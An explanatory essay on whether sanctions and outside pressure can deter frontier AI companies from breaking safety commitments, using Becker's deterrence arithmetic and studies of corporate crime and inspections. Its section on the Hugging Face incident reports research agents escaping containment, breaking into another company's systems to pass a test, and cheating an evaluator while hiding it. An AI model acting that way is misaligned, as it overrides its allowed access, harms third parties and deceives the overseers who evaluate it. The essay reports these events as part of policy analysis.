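# Can outside pressure deter frontier AI companies from breaking their safety commitments?

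## What safety commitments are and what it means to break one

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, most of them have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, disclose what they find and, in some cases, hold a model back. Such a promise is a safety commitment, whether or not it is legally binding. The companies drafted many of these promises themselves, and it is mostly they who check whether the promises are kept.

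Keeping a safety commitment can take time and money while a rival moves ahead. Governments, courts, customers, investors and campaigners can penalize a company that breaks its commitment, and so can employees who act publicly or report to outsiders. If the prospect of these penalties stops the company from breaking its commitment, outside pressure has deterred it. Whether this works depends a good deal on what the company promised and what would count as a breach, and people use the phrase "broken promise" for things that have little in common.

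### What binds a company to its word

Public pledges are the least binding commitments. A government announces them, several companies sign, and a company that then does nothing faces no penalty. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight such commitments. The signatories agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to have outside experts do the same. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments, to research social risks and to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change,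 are very broad. The companies meant to keep all eight commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The pledge applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, so a company could release a weaker one without breaking it.

The pledge that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is more specific. It required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France (archive copy in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Another clause softens these commitments considerably by allowing the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes and their reasons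 in public.

Governments still favor voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of a new document that President Trump published on 29 September 2026. The document covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

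A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which risks it measures and what it will do at each level of risk. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) finds the same three parts in all of them: capability thresholds, a commitment to test whether a model has crossed one, and a commitment to put specified safeguards in place or stop if it has. Twelve developers have published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that outsiders have difficulty determining whether a company has kept them.

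Companies also make promises directly to regulators. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a US Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The centre will notice if the models stop arriving, but that does not guarantee that the companies will keep providing them. Four developers agreed at the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's institute the agreed access. A settlement is stronger because the regulator ends a case in return for promised conduct and can usually go back to court if the company breaks its promise.

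Legal duties bind a company whether or not it agrees to them. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York has passed a similar act. In the European Union, a company can sign a Code of Practice to show that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

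These rules depend heavily on text that the companies write. A commitment that was voluntary in 2024 can become a legal duty, but only if the company puts it in a document the law covers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic responded to SB 53 with a separate, much thinner compliance document and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law's reach.

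### Five things people call breaking a promise

The plainest way to break a commitment is to act against a clear term. In August 2025 xAI published a framework in which it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of how often models lie. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher counters that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. Few cases are clearer than this one, in which a measured score exceeded a numerical limit, but xAI could still argue that it had not broken its commitment.

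A missed deadline is even easier to establish, because it only requires checking dates. The companies that signed in Seoul had agreed to publish a framework by the French summit in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version six months late. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026. However, meeting the deadline is a poor guide to safety, since xAI could have claimed to be on time even if it had published nothing after its first draft.

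It is harder to say whether a company has broken a commitment when the wording is vague. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring a model with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards for models that can also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. If they are right, OpenAI acted against a clear term and the case is like xAI's. As Gallagher points out, nobody has the job of settling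 such a dispute before the model is released, so in practice the release goes ahead on the company's reading.

A company may also keep its promise but fail to show that it did. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google shipped a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later said that Google had carried out additional ones and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the document that reports a model's test results. Gallagher suspects that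 Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. Google may have done everything its framework required, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own statements.

Finally, a company can change a term before its conduct would violate it. The best-known example is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a core commitment to pause development. A court or regulator that enforces a framework's current text could not hold the company to the old term. The Seoul pledge allows such changes if the company explains them. Many critics still feel that the company has broken its word, and they have a case, but it is against the change rather than any later act.

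### What the scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to score how well companies keep a pledge. It assessed all 16 signatories: seven companies from July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge. One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, and another is whether it reports its models' limitations. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024,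 which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

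Model-weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) scored two thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 22.9% elsewhere in the paper, but that cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.

The study does not show that the eleven companies that scored zero on protecting their weights broke their promise to do so. A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish such evidence. A company might protect its weights well but not disclose how, because the details could help attackers. For most indicators, then, a zero means that a company has not shown compliance. A zero on public reporting is closer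 to an actual breach, because companies had promised to publish that information.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because half of them make no models that produce either and so passed by default. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. It is hard to see how else the researchers could have scored a commitment as loose as "protecting children".

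These scores are now two years old, and the newer ones grade companies' safety practices regardless of what the companies promised. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded the companies from A to F. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. DeepSeek failed even though it never signed the Seoul pledge and so cannot have broken it. A company with modest promises could also keep all of them and fail. The institute also had to assume that official company reports were truthful, since it could not check them independently. The fall in OpenAI's grade from C+ to C between the two latest editions therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its commitments.

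### The Hugging Face incident and the vocabulary of deterrence

An incident at OpenAI has influenced most discussion of the subject since the summer of 2026. In May and June, OpenAI was training new research models to work as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It had not given many of them internet access or any way to communicate, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to get online and to communicate. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not understand what it meant, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. From 10 July, agents that were stuck on one of those tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for material that would help them pass. They obtained some private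 data and also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the alarm to the intrusion a day later, and the company announced its role on 21 July. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customers' data and that the model chiefly responsible was never intended for release. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a brief from an international scientific panel also reports that agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

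The attack alone does not settle whether OpenAI broke a commitment. An outsider would have to point to a specific term, such as one about containment during internal testing, and show that OpenAI fell short of it. OpenAI's own policies contained little about notifying outsiders that it could have violated. The company had told the Future of Life Institute, in a survey that spring, that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that California's attorney general nonetheless sued in November, alleging among other things that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

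Whatever its merits, the lawsuit is an attempt to impose a sanction, which is any loss or restriction that someone imposes because of a violation. Fines, damages, court orders, blocked releases, lost business and staff departures are all sanctions. Three properties of a sanction matter for deterrence. Certainty is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction. Severity is the size of the sanction. Swiftness, which criminologists call celerity, is how soon the sanction follows the violation.

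The five failures differ most in certainty. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and anyone who read both xAI's lying score and its rule could compare them. Someone would have to judge the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards, and only someone with access to Google could check its unpublished evaluations. Where a company has already changed the term, certainty falls to roughly nothing, since no violation remains to punish. Severity depends on the company's size, since a fine that would close a small firm may hardly affect one worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Swiftness also varies. A week passed between Google's launch of Deep Think and the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas California filed its suit nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement, and a judgment would take longer still.

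A sanction can deter both the party it punishes (specific deterrence) and others who see the punishment (general deterrence). The lawsuit could make OpenAI more careful, which would be specific deterrence, and it could do the same to Google or xAI, which would be general deterrence. General deterrence is the more ambitious goal, and it depends on what the onlookers think the punishment is for. Rivals may see the case as a warning to keep their promises, but they may equally see it as a reason to promise less or to avoid the kind of accident that makes the news.

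## When a threatened sanction outweighs the gain

Much of the case for outside pressure rests on the idea that a likely punishment deters better than a harsh one. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, applies this idea to AI companies. It argues that certainty "matters far more" than severity, so governments may do better to invest in detecting violations than to raise statutory penalties. It cites a review of research on crime, a very different setting from a company like OpenAI.

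Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. When a frontier AI company decides whether to keep a safety commitment, it weighs the expected cost of breaking it against the gain.
2. A rise in the certainty of a sanction moves the company more than a rise in its severity.
3. The certainty of a sanction is now low.
4. People outside the company can raise it.
5. Therefore, people outside the company can deter it from breaking its safety commitments.

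Studies of how firms respond to inspections and fines are relevant to the first two premises. The third depends on how often outsiders discover a broken commitment and what happens when they do. The fourth depends on what regulators and courts have the power to do, and on whether customers, investors, employees and campaigners penalize a company enough for it to notice.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Outsiders might make a sanction more certain but not certain enough to deter, or the sanction might be so small that its certainty hardly matters. Whether a sanction is certain and large enough is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the standard method comes from the economist Gary Becker.

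### The break-even condition

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to benefit more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so applying it to a company's broken promise requires only a small extension.

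Let g be what the company gains by breaking the promise, S the severity of the sanction in dollars, and p the probability that the company ends up paying it. With probability 1 − p the company keeps g and pays nothing. With probability p it keeps g and pays S. Its average result is

(1 − p) × g + p × (g − S) = g − p × S.

If it keeps the promise, it gains nothing and pays nothing. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average result, will therefore keep its promise when

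p × S ≥ g.

The expected sanction has to be at least as large as the gain. (At exact equality the company is indifferent, and the formula gives it the benefit of the doubt.)

In this formula, the certainty of a sanction matters no more than its size, because a 1% rise in either p or S multiplies the left side by 1.01. The second premise is therefore false for a risk-neutral company. It can look true because people tend to think in percentage points. If p is 4%, adding one percentage point raises it by 25%, which has the same effect as raising the fine by 25%.

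Becker concluded nearly the opposite of "certainty first". Catching and convicting offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Putting certainty first therefore needs a further reason, and there are several possible ones.

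### What would make certainty count for more

The classic candidate explanation for why certainty would deter more than severity is a taste for risk. Compare a 10% chance of a $1 billion fine with a 20% chance of a $500 million fine. Both cost $100 million on average. A risk-averse company responds more to severity, so the first threat deters it more. The second threat is the stronger deterrent for a risk-seeking company, which prefers a smaller chance of a larger fine and so responds more to certainty. Becker showed that this holds generally, and that if offenders do respond more to certainty, the model implies that they are risk-seeking, at least over the range of punishments they face. Mungan and Klick, in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, trace the presumption in favour of certainty back 250 years and find some of its implications about criminals disturbing.

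It is unclear whether OpenAI and xAI are cautious or willing to gamble. A board with a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a lot to lose. But a company that expects the winner of the race to take most of the market may accept a high risk of failure, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The labs' attitude to risk is a reason to put the certainty of punishment first if they are gambling, and to prefer large fines if they are cautious.

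Certainty can also matter more than severity when the authority takes back the gain. The basic formula assumes that a company keeps g even if it pays S. If it has to give up g as well, it ends up with g when it escapes and with −S when it does not, so it complies when p × (S + g) ≥ g. A 1% rise in p now increases the left side by 1%, but a 1% rise in S increases it by less. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2014) uses forfeiture to show that offenders can respond more to certainty than to severity without being risk-seeking. For AI companies, though, much of the gain is a head start. A regulator may be able to order a model off the market, but it cannot give rivals back the months in which the company signed up customers and learned from how they used the model.

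Delay favors certainty over severity only when the extra severity comes later than the rest of the sanction. If a company will pay a single fine in four years, it discounts the whole fine, so a rise in the probability p and an equal percentage rise in the sanction S lose value in the same proportion. The result is different for a court order that puts a company under outside supervision for five years, with the same burden each year. If the company discounts the future at 20% a year, extending the order to ten years adds only about 40% to the burden, because the added years are so far off. Doubling the probability of the five-year order doubles the expected burden. The same reasoning applies to long prison sentences, and Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, show that discounting can make even risk-averse offenders respond more to certainty than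 to severity.

A fine is limited by what the company can pay and by the maximum the law allows. Once it reaches either limit, only a higher p can raise the expected sanction. A start-up with $300 million in assets and $200 million to gain would be deterred only if p were at least two thirds, however large the fine on paper. For a company the size of Google, the legal maximum will usually be far below what it could pay. A catastrophe, however, could cause more damage than even the richest developer could pay for, which is a problem for liability law.

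Finally, people may ignore small risks. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of how the perceived risk of punishment affects behaviour, cites an estimate by the criminologist Paternoster that this risk has little or no effect until it reaches about 30%. Below such a threshold, a tenfold increase in the fine would achieve little or nothing. Tyler ranks the certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its swiftness and then its severity, but stresses that all these effects tend to be weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. This evidence is about individuals, and the 30% figure may not apply to companies. A company that pays lawyers to estimate its legal exposure might take a 10% risk far more seriously than a drug user would.

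### A $200 million delay

Suppose a company has promised to complete certain safety tests before it releases a model. Keeping the promise would delay the release and cost the company $200 million. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

A $1 million fine would not deter the company here. Even if it were certain to pay (p = 1), it would still come out $199 million ahead by breaking its promise, so better detection would not help. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. The fine could even do harm. Tyler cites research suggesting that a penalty can lead people to treat an obligation as something they can pay to avoid, so that those who used to comply out of a sense of duty begin to ask whether complying is worth it.

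If the fine were $1.5 billion instead, the company would break even at p = 200 / 1,500, or about 0.13. That means the authorities would carry out the threat roughly one time in seven or eight, which does not sound hard to arrange.

Becker defined p as the share of all offences that end in conviction, so it covers more than the chance of getting caught. Before a company is punished for breaking a safety commitment, at least four things have to happen: someone outside the company notices, the evidence is good enough to prove a violation, an authority decides to act, and the sanction survives appeal. If each probability is conditional on the steps before it, p is their product. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, p is 0.0375 and the expected sanction is about $56 million, which is too small to make the company delay its model.

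| Change to the chain | p | Expected sanction | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0375 | $56 million | No |
| Outsiders notice every violation | 0.075 | $113 million | No |
| The authority acts on every provable violation | 0.125 | $188 million | No |
| Outsiders notice and can prove every violation | 0.15 | $225 million | Yes |
| The four steps rise to 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.17 | $257 million | Yes |

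No single improvement, even a perfect one, would make the expected sanction outweigh the gain. If outsiders noticed every violation but nothing else changed, the expected sanction would double and still fall well short. The proposed spending on monitoring would probably help more than this suggests, because good records also make a violation easier to prove, and a regulator with strong evidence is more likely to bring a case and win the appeal. But an agency with no budget won't act on even the best evidence.

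Delay weakens deterrence further. If the company expects to pay the $1.5 billion in four years and discounts at 20% a year, the fine has a present value of about $723 million, which raises the break-even p from 0.13 to 0.28.

The Hugging Face incident shows how a case can stall after everyone knows about it. By July, the most obvious plaintiff had dropped out. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the intrusion and instead formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Slabe also cites a legal analysis concluding that the new state AI laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the incident.

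Fifteen states have since demanded records and tighter controls, Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, and in mid-November the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit. This is some evidence for the fourth premise, that outsiders can raise certainty, but the lawsuit also shows how much they depend on the company for proof. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. A loss of control isn't necessarily a broken commitment, and if the allegations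 are true, even an attorney general with subpoena power has so far had trouble finding out which of the incidents broke one.

### The severity floor

Becker remarks that a government that cared only about deterrence could raise the probability of conviction close to 1 and make the punishment exceed the gain. If S is smaller than g, no value of p will deter a violation, since p cannot exceed 1. The fine in the example must therefore be at least $200 million. In practice it must be higher, because no authority catches and punishes everyone. The practical minimum is the gain divided by the highest p that outsiders could realistically achieve, which comes to $400 million if that p is 0.5 and about $5.3 billion if it is the original 0.0375.

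Making punishment more certain before making it more severe is good advice only when the penalty exceeds what a company gains by breaking its commitment. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, more audits and investigators will produce more fines but no more compliance. Once the penalty is large enough, raising certainty may well be more effective than raising the fine, particularly if companies ignore small risks or the fine has already reached its legal limit. People who cite the criminological finding rarely have to worry about this, because a prison sentence is already much worse than the gain from most thefts is good. A fine on a frontier AI company may be smaller than the value of releasing a model on time, so the first question about any proposed penalty is how the two compare.

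That value can also change. Gallagher argues that the pressure on companies to weaken their commitments grows as the commercial stakes rise. If so, a fine that was large enough when the legislature set it can fall below the floor without any change in the law. A company that waits while its competitors release their models loses more than it would if they all had to wait, so a threat that applies to the whole industry lowers g as well as raising the expected sanction. Enforcement against one company at a time lowers g much less.

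Sanctions other than fines fit the same formula, though they are harder to quantify. An order that blocks a release for three months might cost the company more than any fine the law allows, and it also removes some of the head start gained from the violation. Losing a few senior researchers might also be enough to outweigh the gain. Deterrence depends on the total loss that follows from a violation, so several small sanctions can add up to a large one if they are likely to occur together.

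### Whose calculation is it?

One objection is that a company is not a single mind. It does not fear punishment, and the people who decide on a release may not be the ones who know about the safety tests or the ones who will pay the fine. Slabe considers an old version of this objection, that a corporation has "no soul to damn and no body to kick", and replies that when a corporation is convicted, its shareholders risk losing their capital and its officers risk losing their careers and reputations.

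That reply is right but incomplete, because the sanction may affect those people very differently from the company. Suppose the manager who decides on the release owns 0.1% of the company, and the value of her shares changes in proportion to its gains and losses. The $1.5 billion fine would cost her $1.5 million and the $200 million gain would bring her $200,000, so she breaks even at the same p as the company, 0.13. If an on-time release would also earn her a promotion worth $500,000, her gain rises to $700,000 and her break-even p to 0.47. If she expects to have sold her shares and left before the fine arrives, the threat to the company hardly affects her.

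Managers also act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the true one, so outsiders can influence them by changing that perception, at least for a time. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that well-publicised enforcement may matter more for how certain it makes punishment seem than for what it does to the defendant. But Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences only until drivers realised they were still unlikely to get caught. Frontier AI companies' lawyers will follow California's case closely and will probably see through a bluff sooner than drivers did. If the suit ends in a small settlement, the publicity could even lower the companies' estimate of the risk.

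A fair amount of the model still holds despite these complications. Becker did not assume perfect knowledge or instant calculation. Decision-makers need only become less willing to break a promise as their likely losses rise. Tyler gives some reason to expect this of companies, since deterrence works better on economically motivated crimes such as burglary than on crimes of passion. The chain still matters, because a manager who has seen three cases collapse will not much fear a fourth. The floor also still matters, although it now depends on what the manager stands to gain and lose. The exact break-even figures no longer hold, and neither does the equivalence between a 1% rise in certainty and a 1% rise in severity.

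The model is least useful where nobody made a decision. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, its staff did not understand the warning signs in time, and nobody seems to have judged that an attack on another company was worth the risk. The California Attorney General instead describes a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and a company that continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If the state is right, someone made a choice that a larger expected sanction might have changed. If OpenAI is right, the threat of a sanction would have had to influence decisions the company made months earlier about how many people should monitor its agents and who should be told when something looked wrong.

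## What studies of companies show about certainty and severity

The arithmetic gives no general reason why a company should respond more to a likelier sanction than to a larger one. Companies might still do so in practice, and researchers have looked for this effect for decades, mostly in pollution control and workplace safety. Their results are much more mixed than the rule that certainty deters more than severity would suggest. That rule comes from research on a different kind of offender.

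### What the crime research measured

Cesare Beccaria argued more than 250 years ago that a moderate but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one. Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University, the best-known modern defender of this idea, reviewed the evidence in 2013. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, summarized his review for policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), whose first point is that the certainty of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler also ranks certainty first and draws on much of the same literature.

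In *Deterrence*, a later summary of his reviews, Nagin narrows the principle to the certainty of getting caught, because almost all the evidence for certainty concerns that first step from crime to punishment. He says the evidence doesn't show whether making prison mandatory after an arrest deters anyone.

Much of the evidence on certainty comes from changes in police presence. When Washington raised its terror alert level in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall rose by perhaps half, and crime fell. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at crime hot spots reduced calls to the police about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks most of this effect comes from visible officers deterring crimes such as robbery, rather than through arrests. The evidence on severity comes from harsher sentences. Young people in Florida did not noticeably offend less when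 they turned 18 and became subject to the adult courts. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests by about 20% among people who already had two strikes, but the harm from the additional years in prison probably far exceeded the benefit.

These comparisons start from sentences that were already long. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that crime falls steeply with the first increments of punishment and then levels off, so adding five years to a twenty-year sentence deters very little additional crime. For a much lighter punishment, a randomized trial found that the threat of a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. A fine worth a few hours of an AI company's revenue is in the early, steep range, where Nagin's evidence gives no reason to neglect severity.

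An arrested person may lose a job or the respect of family and friends even before a court gets involved. Nagin offers this as one explanation for why certainty seems to matter so much. For a company, the equivalent would be losing customers or staff when someone exposes a broken promise, though how often this happens is a separate empirical question.

### The Campbell review

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, was the first systematic attempt to combine the evidence on companies. It covers 265 studies, published in English before 2012, that evaluated a legal or administrative measure against corporate wrongdoing and included some kind of comparison. Rigorous studies were scarce, so the reviewers set a low standard for method and accepted laboratory experiments, correlations from official records, and surveys in which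 people said what they would do. Nearly half of the effects they calculated concerned environmental offences.

The reviewers sorted the measures into categories, four of which had enough data to analyse: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Regulatory policy meant the routine work that makes it more likely offences will be discovered, such as inspections, and the staff and budgets it requires. The reviewers calculated separate averages for offending by individuals, by companies and across geographic areas. They also separated correlations from differences between groups, since the two can't sensibly be averaged together.

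This produced 25 average effects, of which 16 pointed towards deterrence and 4 were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about one in 25 significant at the usual 5% level. These are the results for companies, where a positive number means less offending:

| What the studies examined | Type of result | Number | Average effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.021 | No |
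| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.204 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation over time | 2 | −0.053 | No |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | No |
| Regulatory policy | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.871 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation over time | 4 | −0.169 | No |
| Regulatory policy | Difference between groups over time | 2 | 0.48 | No |
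| Several measures combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | Yes |

The average effect of punitive sanctions was not statistically significant for companies, individuals or areas. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.204 estimate runs from −1.10 to 1.50, which is compatible with a large reduction in offending, a large increase or no effect. This category also doesn't isolate severity, because the reviewers included the likelihood of prosecution in it along with the size of fines.

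Regulatory policy is the review's closest measure of certainty, and the results for it conflict. Eight comparisons between groups of companies show a large deterrent effect, while eighteen correlations show slightly more offending where there was more regulation. The review's conclusion omits the first result and states that regulatory policy had no significant effect on companies. Simpson and colleagues speculate that beyond some point regulation provokes defiance. A simpler explanation may be that agencies send their inspectors to the worst offenders. The companies with the most inspections would then also have the most violations, even if every inspection prevented some. Most of the studies could not rule this out, because they did not establish whether the inspections or the violations came first.

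Combined measures had the most consistent effect, though a correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation in offending. The reviewers suggest that a mixture of tools may work better than any single one. However, some of the studies in this category did not examine a mixture of tools. They merged several survey questions into one index, for example on how likely people thought an inspection was and how likely they thought a prosecution was. Some of the advantage of combined measures could come from this merging, because an index is usually less noisy than a single question, and less noisy measures tend to show stronger correlations.

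Studies with weaker methods tended to find more deterrence. Effects were larger in studies without an experimental design and in studies of sanctions that did not control for other influences. They were also usually larger where researchers relied on self-reports instead of official records. Older studies found more deterrence than newer ones in seven of the eight groups where the reviewers could compare them. The reviewers suspect this is because the older studies were less rigorous. When researchers compare prosecuted companies with others, for instance, they may attribute to prosecution an effect that came from the bad publicity. If the effect keeps shrinking as methods improve, the true figure is probably towards the low end of the averages.

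Four of the reviewers repeated the exercise two years later with 80 effects from 58 studies. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) did report that regulatory policy had a significant effect at company level, though not in every type of study. They again found that only combined measures deterred consistently, and they recommended regular inspections together with some cooperation and education. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) is a reply by Braithwaite, a criminologist whose ideas about escalating sanctions the team had drawn on. He found the conclusions credible within the limits of the data and was particularly struck by the result for inspections. He also questioned whether counting offences is the right test, since what policymakers mainly want from workplace safety laws is fewer deaths and injuries.

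The team later became more sceptical of its method. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used the same data to argue that pooling is problematic when studies define "corporate crime" differently. An average over price-fixing, oil spills and missing paperwork may not describe any of them. Single studies with a clear setting and a good design are more informative here.

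### Do inspections work?

Some of the best evidence comes from workplace safety, where regulators have sometimes chosen whom to inspect by lottery. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces the regulator had picked at random with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The design is slightly weaker than the title suggests, because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw and instead chose the comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. The US Department of Labor, in an appraisal with the same title, therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate.

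*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, describes a later study by the same three researchers, which the foundation funded. It covered 13,251 hazardous American workplaces between 2001 and 2010, some of them chosen for inspection by a proper lottery. Over four years, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others (p = 0.07, just short of statistical significance). This probably understates the effect of an inspection, because the regulator never inspected about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of the others within three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection in a federal programme of this kind prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They also calculate that the regulator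 could have prevented up to twice as many by sending inspectors where they would help most.

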